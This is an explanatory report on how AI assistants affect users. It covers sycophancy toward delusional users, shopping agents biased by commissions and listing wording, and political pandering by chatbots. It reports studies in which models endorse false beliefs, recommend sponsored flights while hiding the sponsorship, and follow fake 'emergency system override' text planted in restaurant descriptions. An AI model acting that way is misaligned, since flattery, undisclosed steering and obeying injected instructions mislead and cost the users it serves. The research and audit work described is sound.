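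Some newer models respond better to delusional users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. GPT-4o produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, about 50% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the models tested, newer or larger ones did not reliably behave better.

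The replays put each model into a conversation that an older model had already led astray, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have let the conversation go that far. They do show that a long history makes responses worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

*FIGS* (2026), which tested eight models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also found that sycophancy builds up over a conversation. The models were often sycophantic, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. Many tests consist of a single question and would miss nearly all of these failures.

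### Reducing sycophancy

Developers could correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the novelist example, subtracting 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference, and the model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. The researchers prove that this penalty is the smallest change to the training that prevents agreement from increasing. They did not test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect, however, because a reply can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to flatter in ways the detector misses, just as the booking assistant stopped lying and started discouraging trips instead.

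Changing the instructions takes less work. In *FIGS*, a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. However, seven of them became more likely to withhold support that the user deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Meng had warned of a similar problem. A person who has just left a violent partner and asks whether she did the right thing needs a clear yes, and a model trained or told to resist agreement may hedge.

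A more selective approach is to tell the model when caution is needed. In tests with simulated users, *AI Psychosis* (2026) gave models a score for how delusional the user's messages seemed. In one example, the model without the score elaborated on a user's belief that others were persecuting them. With the score, it avoided endorsing the belief and suggested other support. This approach would depend on accurate scores, since a false alarm could lead the model to treat an unusual but sane idea as a symptom.

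Labels and warnings look less promising against flattery than they did against political persuasion. Knowing that an AI had written the reply did not protect participants in the *Science* experiments, and the accountant who believed in a false universe kept spiralling after he began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. People may be less willing to heed a warning when they want to be told they are right than when they want a political argument to be wrong.

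Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release, since companies have little commercial reason to reduce something users like. Such tests might have stopped the GPT-4o update. To catch a model like the one that encouraged only 2% of its users, the tests would also need to include long conversations with people who seem lonely, gullible or unwell.

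## Decisions handed to AI agents

Persuasion, companionship and flattery work by changing what a user thinks or feels, but an AI agent can change what happens to a user without doing so. A social media feed leaves the choice to the user, whereas an agent can choose a suitcase and buy it without mentioning the alternatives. Experiments have found that such choices are easy to bias and that users often don't notice. However, most of these experiments took place in simulated shops, and few measured whether buyers ended up worse off.

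### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy her a good carry-on suitcase for about £100. Several parties could influence what she gets:

| Step | Who could tilt the result | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | The provider, by choosing what the agent asks; the model, by guessing what "good" means | Any questions the agent asked |
| Searching | The operator of a search tool, by inserting paid results | Usually nothing |
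| Shortlisting | The provider, by favouring products that pay it commission; a seller, through the wording of a listing | The shortlist, if the agent shows one |
| Choosing | The same parties; the model, by favouring whatever comes first | One suitcase and some reasons for it |
| Paying | The provider, by favouring a particular shop; a seller's agent, by bargaining better | The shop and the price |

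An AI agent can steer a sale through the questions it chooses to ask. It might ask someone buying a suitcase whether she would like a built-in charger but not whether she would accept last year's model, which would lead her towards more expensive suitcases without telling her anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility in a synthetic test, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

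When agents search, they often call outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 open MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. That count leaves out servers that require a login, which outnumber the open ones. Of the 6,499 advertisements collected, just 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. Adding an intention to buy to a query often changed which advertisements the tool returned, but not how it labelled them. Even a clear label is only text in the model's input, so the user learns of it only if the model passes it on.

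Some agents only produce a shortlist. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models a shop in which an AI filters the range and the customer chooses from what remains. In such a shop, the woman would choose the suitcase herself, but she could not choose one the AI had left out, even if she would have liked it.

Payment systems can record what she agreed to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Google protocol that uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments by agents. A signed mandate could help prove that she authorised the purchase, but it would not show whether the agent chose well.

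### A hidden commission

Suppose the agent buys the suitcase with the highest score, where

score = value to the user + w × commission

and w is the weight that the provider puts on its own income. One suitcase is worth 100 to the woman and pays no commission. Another is worth 92 and pays 5. The worse suitcase wins if 92 + 5w is more than 100, which happens once w exceeds 1.6. With w at 1 it scores 97 and loses, and with w at 2 it scores 102 and wins.

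She can't work out w from the suitcase that arrives, because it is decent and the agent can give true reasons for choosing it. She could see a problem only if she knew that the other suitcase existed and how well it would have suited her. Even then, she couldn't rule out a mistake, because an honest agent with w at zero would have made the same choice if it had overestimated the second suitcase by more than 8 points.

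The formula also limits how much she can lose in one purchase. With w at 2 and a commission of 5, the agent adds 10 points to the second suitcase, so it would never pass over a suitcase that was more than 10 points better. The commission changes the outcome only when the products are fairly close, which is when a buyer is least likely to notice.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to the choices of language models acting as flight-booking assistants, varying the user's wealth and the commission the company would earn. Most models' recommendations depended on how much the cost would matter to the user, but varied less consistently with the size of the commission. Many models recommended the sponsored flight at a high rate regardless of the commission. This is more like a fixed bonus for sponsors than a weight on commission, although a model that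 nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room to respond to a larger payment.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used the system prompt to suggest that the model favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to users who seemed poor.

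In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models brought up the sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight, did not mention it 98% of the time.

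One suggestion from the operator in a system prompt was enough to get these models to favour advertisers, though the results don't show that they would do so on their own. ChatGPT's own advertisements, by contrast, appear separately below the reply, according to an audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite.

Users may have an easy defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment with 12 models, got a similar baseline, and then tested short requests that a user could add. The most effective, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify. However, it can include only what the agent found, and it doesn't help someone who has told the agent to go ahead and buy.

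Telling a model whose interests to serve was less reliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only for the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often.

### Shoppers steered by a chatbot

The flight experiments had no human customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

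| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

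The accuracy figure is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people noticed no bias, and in the group with the openly persuasive chatbot and no labels, only 22% noticed any.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. It then praised the sponsored books, but how it treated the other books better predicted what people chose. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the others or described them in a perfunctory way. The researchers didn't vary these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal, but it suggests that a chatbot can lead people to dismiss options it still shows them.

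The small drop in the labelled group could have been chance. Its members knew that the chatbot had a motive, and a warning about motives had halved the effect of political persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. But people may care less about resisting when choosing a novel than when defending an opinion.

The experiment did not show that the steering left people worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were a random selection from lists of popular titles, so on average they were as good as the rest. A real sponsor might pay to promote something more expensive or worse.

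### Biases that no one paid for

A model's own tendencies can also determine what it buys. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly varied the prices, ratings and badges, and had each of three models make nearly 4,000 choices.

An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position on the page also affected selection, but differently for each model. All three favoured the top row, while GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two columns. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of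 the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which also persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulated a market in which agents for customers exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. A business in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

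But the stronger models in this market showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, which seems to conflict with the results from the mock shop. One difference is that Microsoft's agents could contact businesses and ask questions, whereas the agents in the shop chose directly from the page. List order may matter less when agents have something else to base their choice on.

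Newer models do better at simple tasks, such as picking the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, but GPT-4.1 still failed about 9% of the time when the discount was small. Other biases do not steadily decrease. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one, which shows that a provider could change the direction of a bias without users knowing. In the flight experiment, larger Claude and Gemini models were better than smaller ones at putting the user first, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models were worse. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how biased today's best agents are.

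### Sellers who write for machines

Sellers can take advantage of these habits. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured what a single sentence in a listing is worth. They showed models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one of them saying, for example, that experts recommended it or that more than 100,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time.

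When prices were equal, six of the additions won at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally powerful. But the price increase needed to cancel each one out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest would be worth about $21 to the seller. The model may have been responding rationally, since popularity can be a sign of quality, but the seller wrote the sentence and the model could not check it. Most of the models were fairly old, and the main one was GPT-4o.

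Sellers can automate the search for better wording. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases, the new text made no detectable difference. In the rest, the gains could be large, and one phone cover's market share rose by 23.6 percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues also tried outright deception, including invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rival restaurants, and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business whose description contained the fake instructions. A person who saw "emergency system override" in a restaurant's description would probably go elsewhere, but a customer who had left the choice to an agent would never read it.

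### Bargaining through a weaker agent

Agents can also differ in how well they negotiate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted and haggled with the other employees' agents, without checking back before agreeing a price. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

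Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. The sample is too small to show that nobody noticed, and the participants were colleagues trading small items. But the result makes sense, since $38 for a broken bike seems reasonable to someone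 who doesn't know that another agent got $65.

Better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to what people paid or received after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

### Personal judgments

People also hand over decisions in which no one is selling them anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study used a language model to look for signs that users were leaving Claude moral judgments, such as whether a partner was abusive, or decisions and actions that depended on the users' own values. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending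 the message.

Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. In these cases, users systematically left moral judgments to Claude or handed over decisions in many areas of life. Mild cases made up between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative assumption, the two severe rates would mean about 48,000 and 17,000 conversations a day.

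Conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs, were more common where decisions are personal. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The word "potential" matters because somebody who asks a friend what to text after a first date is also delegating, and may be glad of the result. Sharma and colleagues found clearer signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message would not tell the chatbot.

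The researchers also judged each conversation separately. A person who asked Claude to make one small decision in each of fifty conversations might depend on it heavily without any single conversation looking serious. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might only reflect a change in who gave ratings.

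### How many people let an agent buy

AI products that can complete a purchase are already on the market. Allouah and colleagues note that OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy things inside ChatGPT, in September 2025. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites, and Alexa for Shopping.

The available figures are mostly about AI helping people choose. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Someone who asked a chatbot about running shoes and then bought a pair from a shop's website could count towards both. The figures do not measure how many people let software make the final choice, so the experiment with eBooks may be closer to current shopping than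 the simulated markets.

### Could agents protect their users?

An agent can read hundreds of listings where a person may look only at the first page, but agents in Microsoft's simulation did worse when they had more options. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers close to the best possible result when a perfect search gave them the three most suitable businesses. When agents received 100 ordinary search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers, minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they had to choose from.

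Agents may also be less receptive to advertising. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 8% and 9%, but advertisers pay largely for a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 3.4, and the tag multiplied them by 0.87, so a product that gained both would still have much better odds than before. An agent also can't penalise an advertisement that it doesn't recognise as one.

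The detailed records that agents can leave are a more promising safeguard. A log could show which products the agent found, what it compared and what it paid, whereas a person who buys a suitcase leaves little trace of the ones they rejected. A single log may not reveal a hidden commission, but an auditor could test whether commissions sway the agent by repeatedly offering it two equally good products and tossing a coin each time to decide which one pays a commission. An agent that ignored commissions would choose the product with the commission half the time. If it chose that product 60% of the time, about 200 trials would usually be enough to detect the bias. The provider would have to cooperate, because outsiders can't set the commissions.

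Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how each shopping model responds to prices, positions and badges. Pouryousef and colleagues want every paid item in a tool's results to carry a standard note with the advertiser's name, the reason the item appeared and the link's destination. The user's app could then display the note regardless of what the model wrote. Tool operators inserted at least half of the advertisements in the census themselves, so the standard would have to cover every operator, including any that want to conceal their advertising.

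### Disclosure rules and duties of loyalty

General advertising law already covers some of this conduct. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure of advertising and has treated an apparently objective ranking as deceptive when companies had secretly paid for their places. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to be labelled as one and to show who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that these rules are written for a person who sees the advertisement next to its label. If an agent reads the advertisement and buys the product, the person may see neither. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions for people "simply don't exist yet".

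Lawmakers could go further and impose a duty of loyalty, like the one trustees and lawyers owe the people they act for. An agent's provider would then have to put the user's interests before its own. In the suitcase example, the provider would have to set w to zero or pass the commission on to the woman. If she received the commission, the second suitcase would be worth 92 + 5 = 97 to her, and the agent would buy the better one.

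Enforcing the duty would be hard because a disloyal choice can look exactly like an honest mistake. To tell them apart, regulators would need audits that vary commissions at random. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from their commercial aims, which would give inspectors something to check besides the agent's choices. A duty of loyalty alone would not stop an agent from accepting the first offer or relying on an award the seller invented, since the provider may gain nothing from either. To cover those failures, the law would also have to require reasonable competence.

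## The case that the comparison overstates the danger

Some writers expect AI assistants to repair part of the damage people blame on social media. They point out that assistants tend to give everyone similar, mainstream answers, and that companies whose customers pay for correct answers have a reason to provide them. The evidence for this view is strongest on settled facts. On contested political questions, chatbots often move towards what the user already believes, and the most widely used assistant now earns money from advertising, as social media does.

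### Starting from a lower estimate

Anyone who predicts the effects of assistants from those of feeds is in effect multiplying the harm feeds did by how much stronger or weaker assistants are. Suppose someone believes that social media lowers the average user's wellbeing by 0.5 SD and that assistants are twice as harmful. They would predict a fall of 1 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile. If they started instead from 0.06 SD, the measured benefit of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election, they would predict a fall of 0.12 SD, to about the 45th percentile.

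The comparison also depends on why feeds had their effects. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams disputes the usual account that engagement-maximising algorithms polarised voters and fuelled right-wing populism. He argues that social media mainly removed the gatekeepers at newspapers and broadcasters, which revealed and normalised beliefs that many people already held. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, adds that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to rise in the 1970s, long before feeds existed. The Independent describes a simulated platform that developed some of the main problems of social media even though it had no recommendation algorithm and its users could only post, repost and follow each other.

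If feeds caused trouble mostly by letting people address one another in public, we have less reason to expect the same trouble from a private conversation with software. But the simulation shows only that such problems can arise without ranking. On X, turning ranking on did change some political views. We also can't use a low estimate of the harm from feeds to judge how much harm assistants do through abilities that feeds lacked.

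### Why assistants might bring opinions together

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides media into two kinds. Diverging media give people access to more varied accounts of the world, so their beliefs move apart. His examples are social media and the printing press, which helped Protestants spread their ideas. Converging media give people a shared account. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three network newscasts, which relied on much the same official sources.

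Matthews thinks AI assistants are a converging medium. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. Many conservatives disliked these answers, but Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar ones. Companies train their models in similar ways on similar text, and a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it instructions or context.

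In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence away from experts, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Roper (2026) quotes this passage in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Williams also thinks people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot, because human experts can seem condescending when they correct someone, and a chatbot doesn't threaten the person's status in the same way.

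The way chatbots are trained gives some reason to expect mainstream answers. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals make up a much larger share of training text than of the internet, and that post-training teaches models to defer to mainstream experts. The article argues that when a chatbot makes a mistake, it is more likely to garble something conventional than to invent a fringe theory. It also describes an experiment in which Kelsey Piper asked three chatbots the same 15 questions in several languages. The chatbots tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them.

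Changing a model's whole outlook can be difficult. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media was biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI reversed many of the changes. But an owner can still direct what a model writes about one subject. Velez and colleagues did this for basic income with a hidden paragraph of instructions.

There is some evidence that users learn from these answers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people researching issues such as immigration and climate change gained as much political knowledge from a language model as from Google Search. That makes assistants a reasonable substitute for search, though other research suggests that people may gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries.

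### The Financial Times analysis

The best-known attempt to measure convergence is John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

Burn-Murdoch used no human participants for the part about chatbots. A critique in UnHerd (2026) explains that he had language models play the users. He gave half of them opinions based on the survey and left the other half without any. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the chatbots, and he estimated where each would end up with a weighted average:

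final opinion = 0.8 × initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

By this measure, every chatbot moved people away from the extremes. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but hardline conservatives towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch also found that conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, were more common among people who post on social media than among the whole population, and that the chatbots almost never agreed with such beliefs.

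Burn-Murdoch's formula assumes that each user moves 20% of the way toward the chatbot's answer. Suppose one user starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, another starts at 20, and the chatbot answers 45 to both. They end at 81 and 25, so the gap between them falls from 70 points to 56. Any answer would shrink the gap by the same fifth, provided that both users got it. The analysis can therefore show that chatbots' answers are more moderate than many people's opinions, but the size of the effect on people comes from the 20% that Burn-Murdoch chose.

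He cited the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues to justify that figure. The critique in UnHerd objects that the models in that study had instructions to persuade people, and that its results don't support a general shift of 20% towards whatever a chatbot answers. In the example, the first user moves 9 points, about as far as people moved in the study when a model tried its best to persuade them. An ordinary answer would probably move someone less. The critique also doubts that one language model's response to another is a good guide to how a person would respond.

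The scale is also a problem. From Arse to Elbow concluded, after an online discussion of the data with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey questions had been chosen to accentuate differences between the parties, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the movement away from the extreme left was away from fairly ordinary Democratic opinions.

The results are also consistent with opinion gathering around two centres instead of one. If conservatives mostly chose Grok and liberals mostly chose ChatGPT, both groups might become more moderate while still getting different answers.

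### Chatbots that move towards the user

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated users but reached a much less hopeful conclusion. The researchers had a DeepSeek model play five characters, ranging from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist, each in confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions. In January and February 2026, these characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with GPT-4o and Grok, arguing for their views without stating their ideology outright. The researchers ran each of the 15 versions 100 times.

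The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

The simulated user was told to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation with one code word if the chatbot had come to agree and another if it never would. This may have produced too many successes, because the model playing the user made that judgment and could mistake a polite concession for agreement. But the simulated users seldom changed their own positions, so the agreement did not come from them giving way to the chatbot.

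A chatbot could also agree with much of what these characters argued without endorsing anything false. For example, the right-wing populist's case on vaccines included the claim that people have a right to question official medical advice. A chatbot can accept that and still reject the claim that vaccines are dangerous.

Bisbee and colleagues asked the models factual questions after the conversations, and the answers suggest that this often happened. GPT-4o and Grok almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever they had been talking to. Answers about the main cause of global warming also barely varied. The exception was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-4o clearly denied this over 85% of the time with liberals and centrists, but only 60% to 70% of the time with the right-wing populist. The softer answers typically acknowledged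 people's concerns before reporting that investigations had found no evidence.

The tailoring extended to subjects with little to do with politics. GPT-4o recommended health-food restaurants to the left-wing activist about three times as often as to anyone else. Grok recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to that activist.

Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, since the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. To see whether something similar happens with real users, they examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording from −1, if it used only liberal terms such as "undocumented worker", to 1, if it used only conservative ones such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points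 higher on average. Copying someone's vocabulary is a much weaker form of accommodation than agreeing with them, and these chatbots ran on the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, the pattern suggests that the audit's findings were not due entirely to its use of artificial users.

### How both findings can be true

Burn-Murdoch estimated how far users' positions would move towards the chatbot's, while Bisbee and colleagues measured whether the chatbot shifted its position towards the user's. Both can happen in the same conversation.

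In the earlier example, suppose the chatbot starts at 45 but moves halfway towards each user's opinion. It now answers 67.5 to the user at 90 and 32.5 to the user at 20. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, the users end at 85.5 and 22.5. The gap between them falls from 70 points to 63, half as much as it would if the chatbot answered 45 to both. An auditor would find that the chatbot pandered to both users, even though both became more moderate.

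However, the formula can't detect the outcome critics fear most. If the chatbot agreed with each user, the gap would stay at 70, because averaging an opinion with itself leaves it unchanged. Real people may become more certain when something agrees with them, as they did in the experiments on personal quarrels. Neither study had human participants, so neither could measure that effect in politics.

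The chatbot's answer also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they checked which group each model's answers were closer to. They then repeated the questions with one added sentence about the person asking.

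| Person asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figures above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican one. The sentence about a progressive Democrat had much less effect, partly because the models had less room to move further left.

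The models also seem to have made assumptions about who was asking when the question didn't say. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them who the person probably was, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. The researchers note that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. But if these accounts are roughly right, some of the apparent consensus among chatbots comes from tailoring answers to the same imagined user.

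Most of the survey questions concern attitudes rather than facts, so this result doesn't conflict with the steady answers on vaccines. Together, the studies suggest that convergence is most likely when someone asks a short factual question and the chatbot has little information about them. Pandering is more likely when the chatbot has information about the user's politics and the question has several reasonable answers.

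It is uncertain which kind of conversation matters more. Matthews expects short questions with little context to affect society more, and notes that about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information or advice. Sycophancy is his main doubt, though he expects the cost of lawsuits to make companies reduce it. Greater use of memory could weaken convergence. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views.

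### Whether customers reward accuracy

Williams also expects companies to compete to build accurate systems, the news site Hvylya reports. Social media companies had little reason to make their feeds accurate, because a false post could hold people's attention as well as a true one. An AI assistant's customers often want something that works. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and a law firm that submits an invented precedent to a court will hesitate to renew its contract for the assistant.

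The incentive to give accurate answers is strongest where customers can check them. Someone who asks whether immigration lowers wages usually can't, and may judge the reply by how well it fits what they already think. Businesses' demand for accurate research and code might still benefit other users if a company offers everyone the same model. But the company can give its free product different instructions or train a separate model for it.

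The way a company charges also affects what it gains from engagement. An extra hour of conversation gives a company more chances to show advertisements if it sells them, but under a flat monthly subscription it uses computing power without bringing in more money. A subscription business still needs people to renew, so it has a reason to make them like the product. In April 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

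### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by February users of the free version were seeing them. Within six weeks, the advertising business was earning at an annual rate of more than $100 million, according to Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. By the end of August, the rate had reached $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

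In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized figures project recent revenue over a full year, so a busy shopping period inflates them. Even $3 billion a year would be only about $3 for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users. Advertising will supply less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. The company also sells subscriptions, business products and developer access to its models.

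Other large companies are also connecting assistants to advertising. William Brady and Eli Finkel of Northwestern University wrote in June that Google had told advertisers it planned to put advertisements in Gemini during 2026. Meta was already using people's interactions with its assistant to target advertisements on its other platforms. A company that does this can profit from what users disclose without showing them advertisements in the conversation.

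OpenAI has promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Brady and Finkel think the promise doesn't address the main danger, which is that a company dependent on advertising will gradually design its product to keep people using it. OpenAI could keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers and still release whichever of two model versions brought people back more often. If people prefer to hear that they are right, that version might be the more flattering one.

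They support this prediction with the history of feeds. Facebook adopted its first engagement-based ranking in 2009 to increase use, and they describe polarisation as an unintended by-product. They also point out that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories had instructions to challenge those beliefs. A company that wanted to maximise engagement would have little reason to give such instructions.

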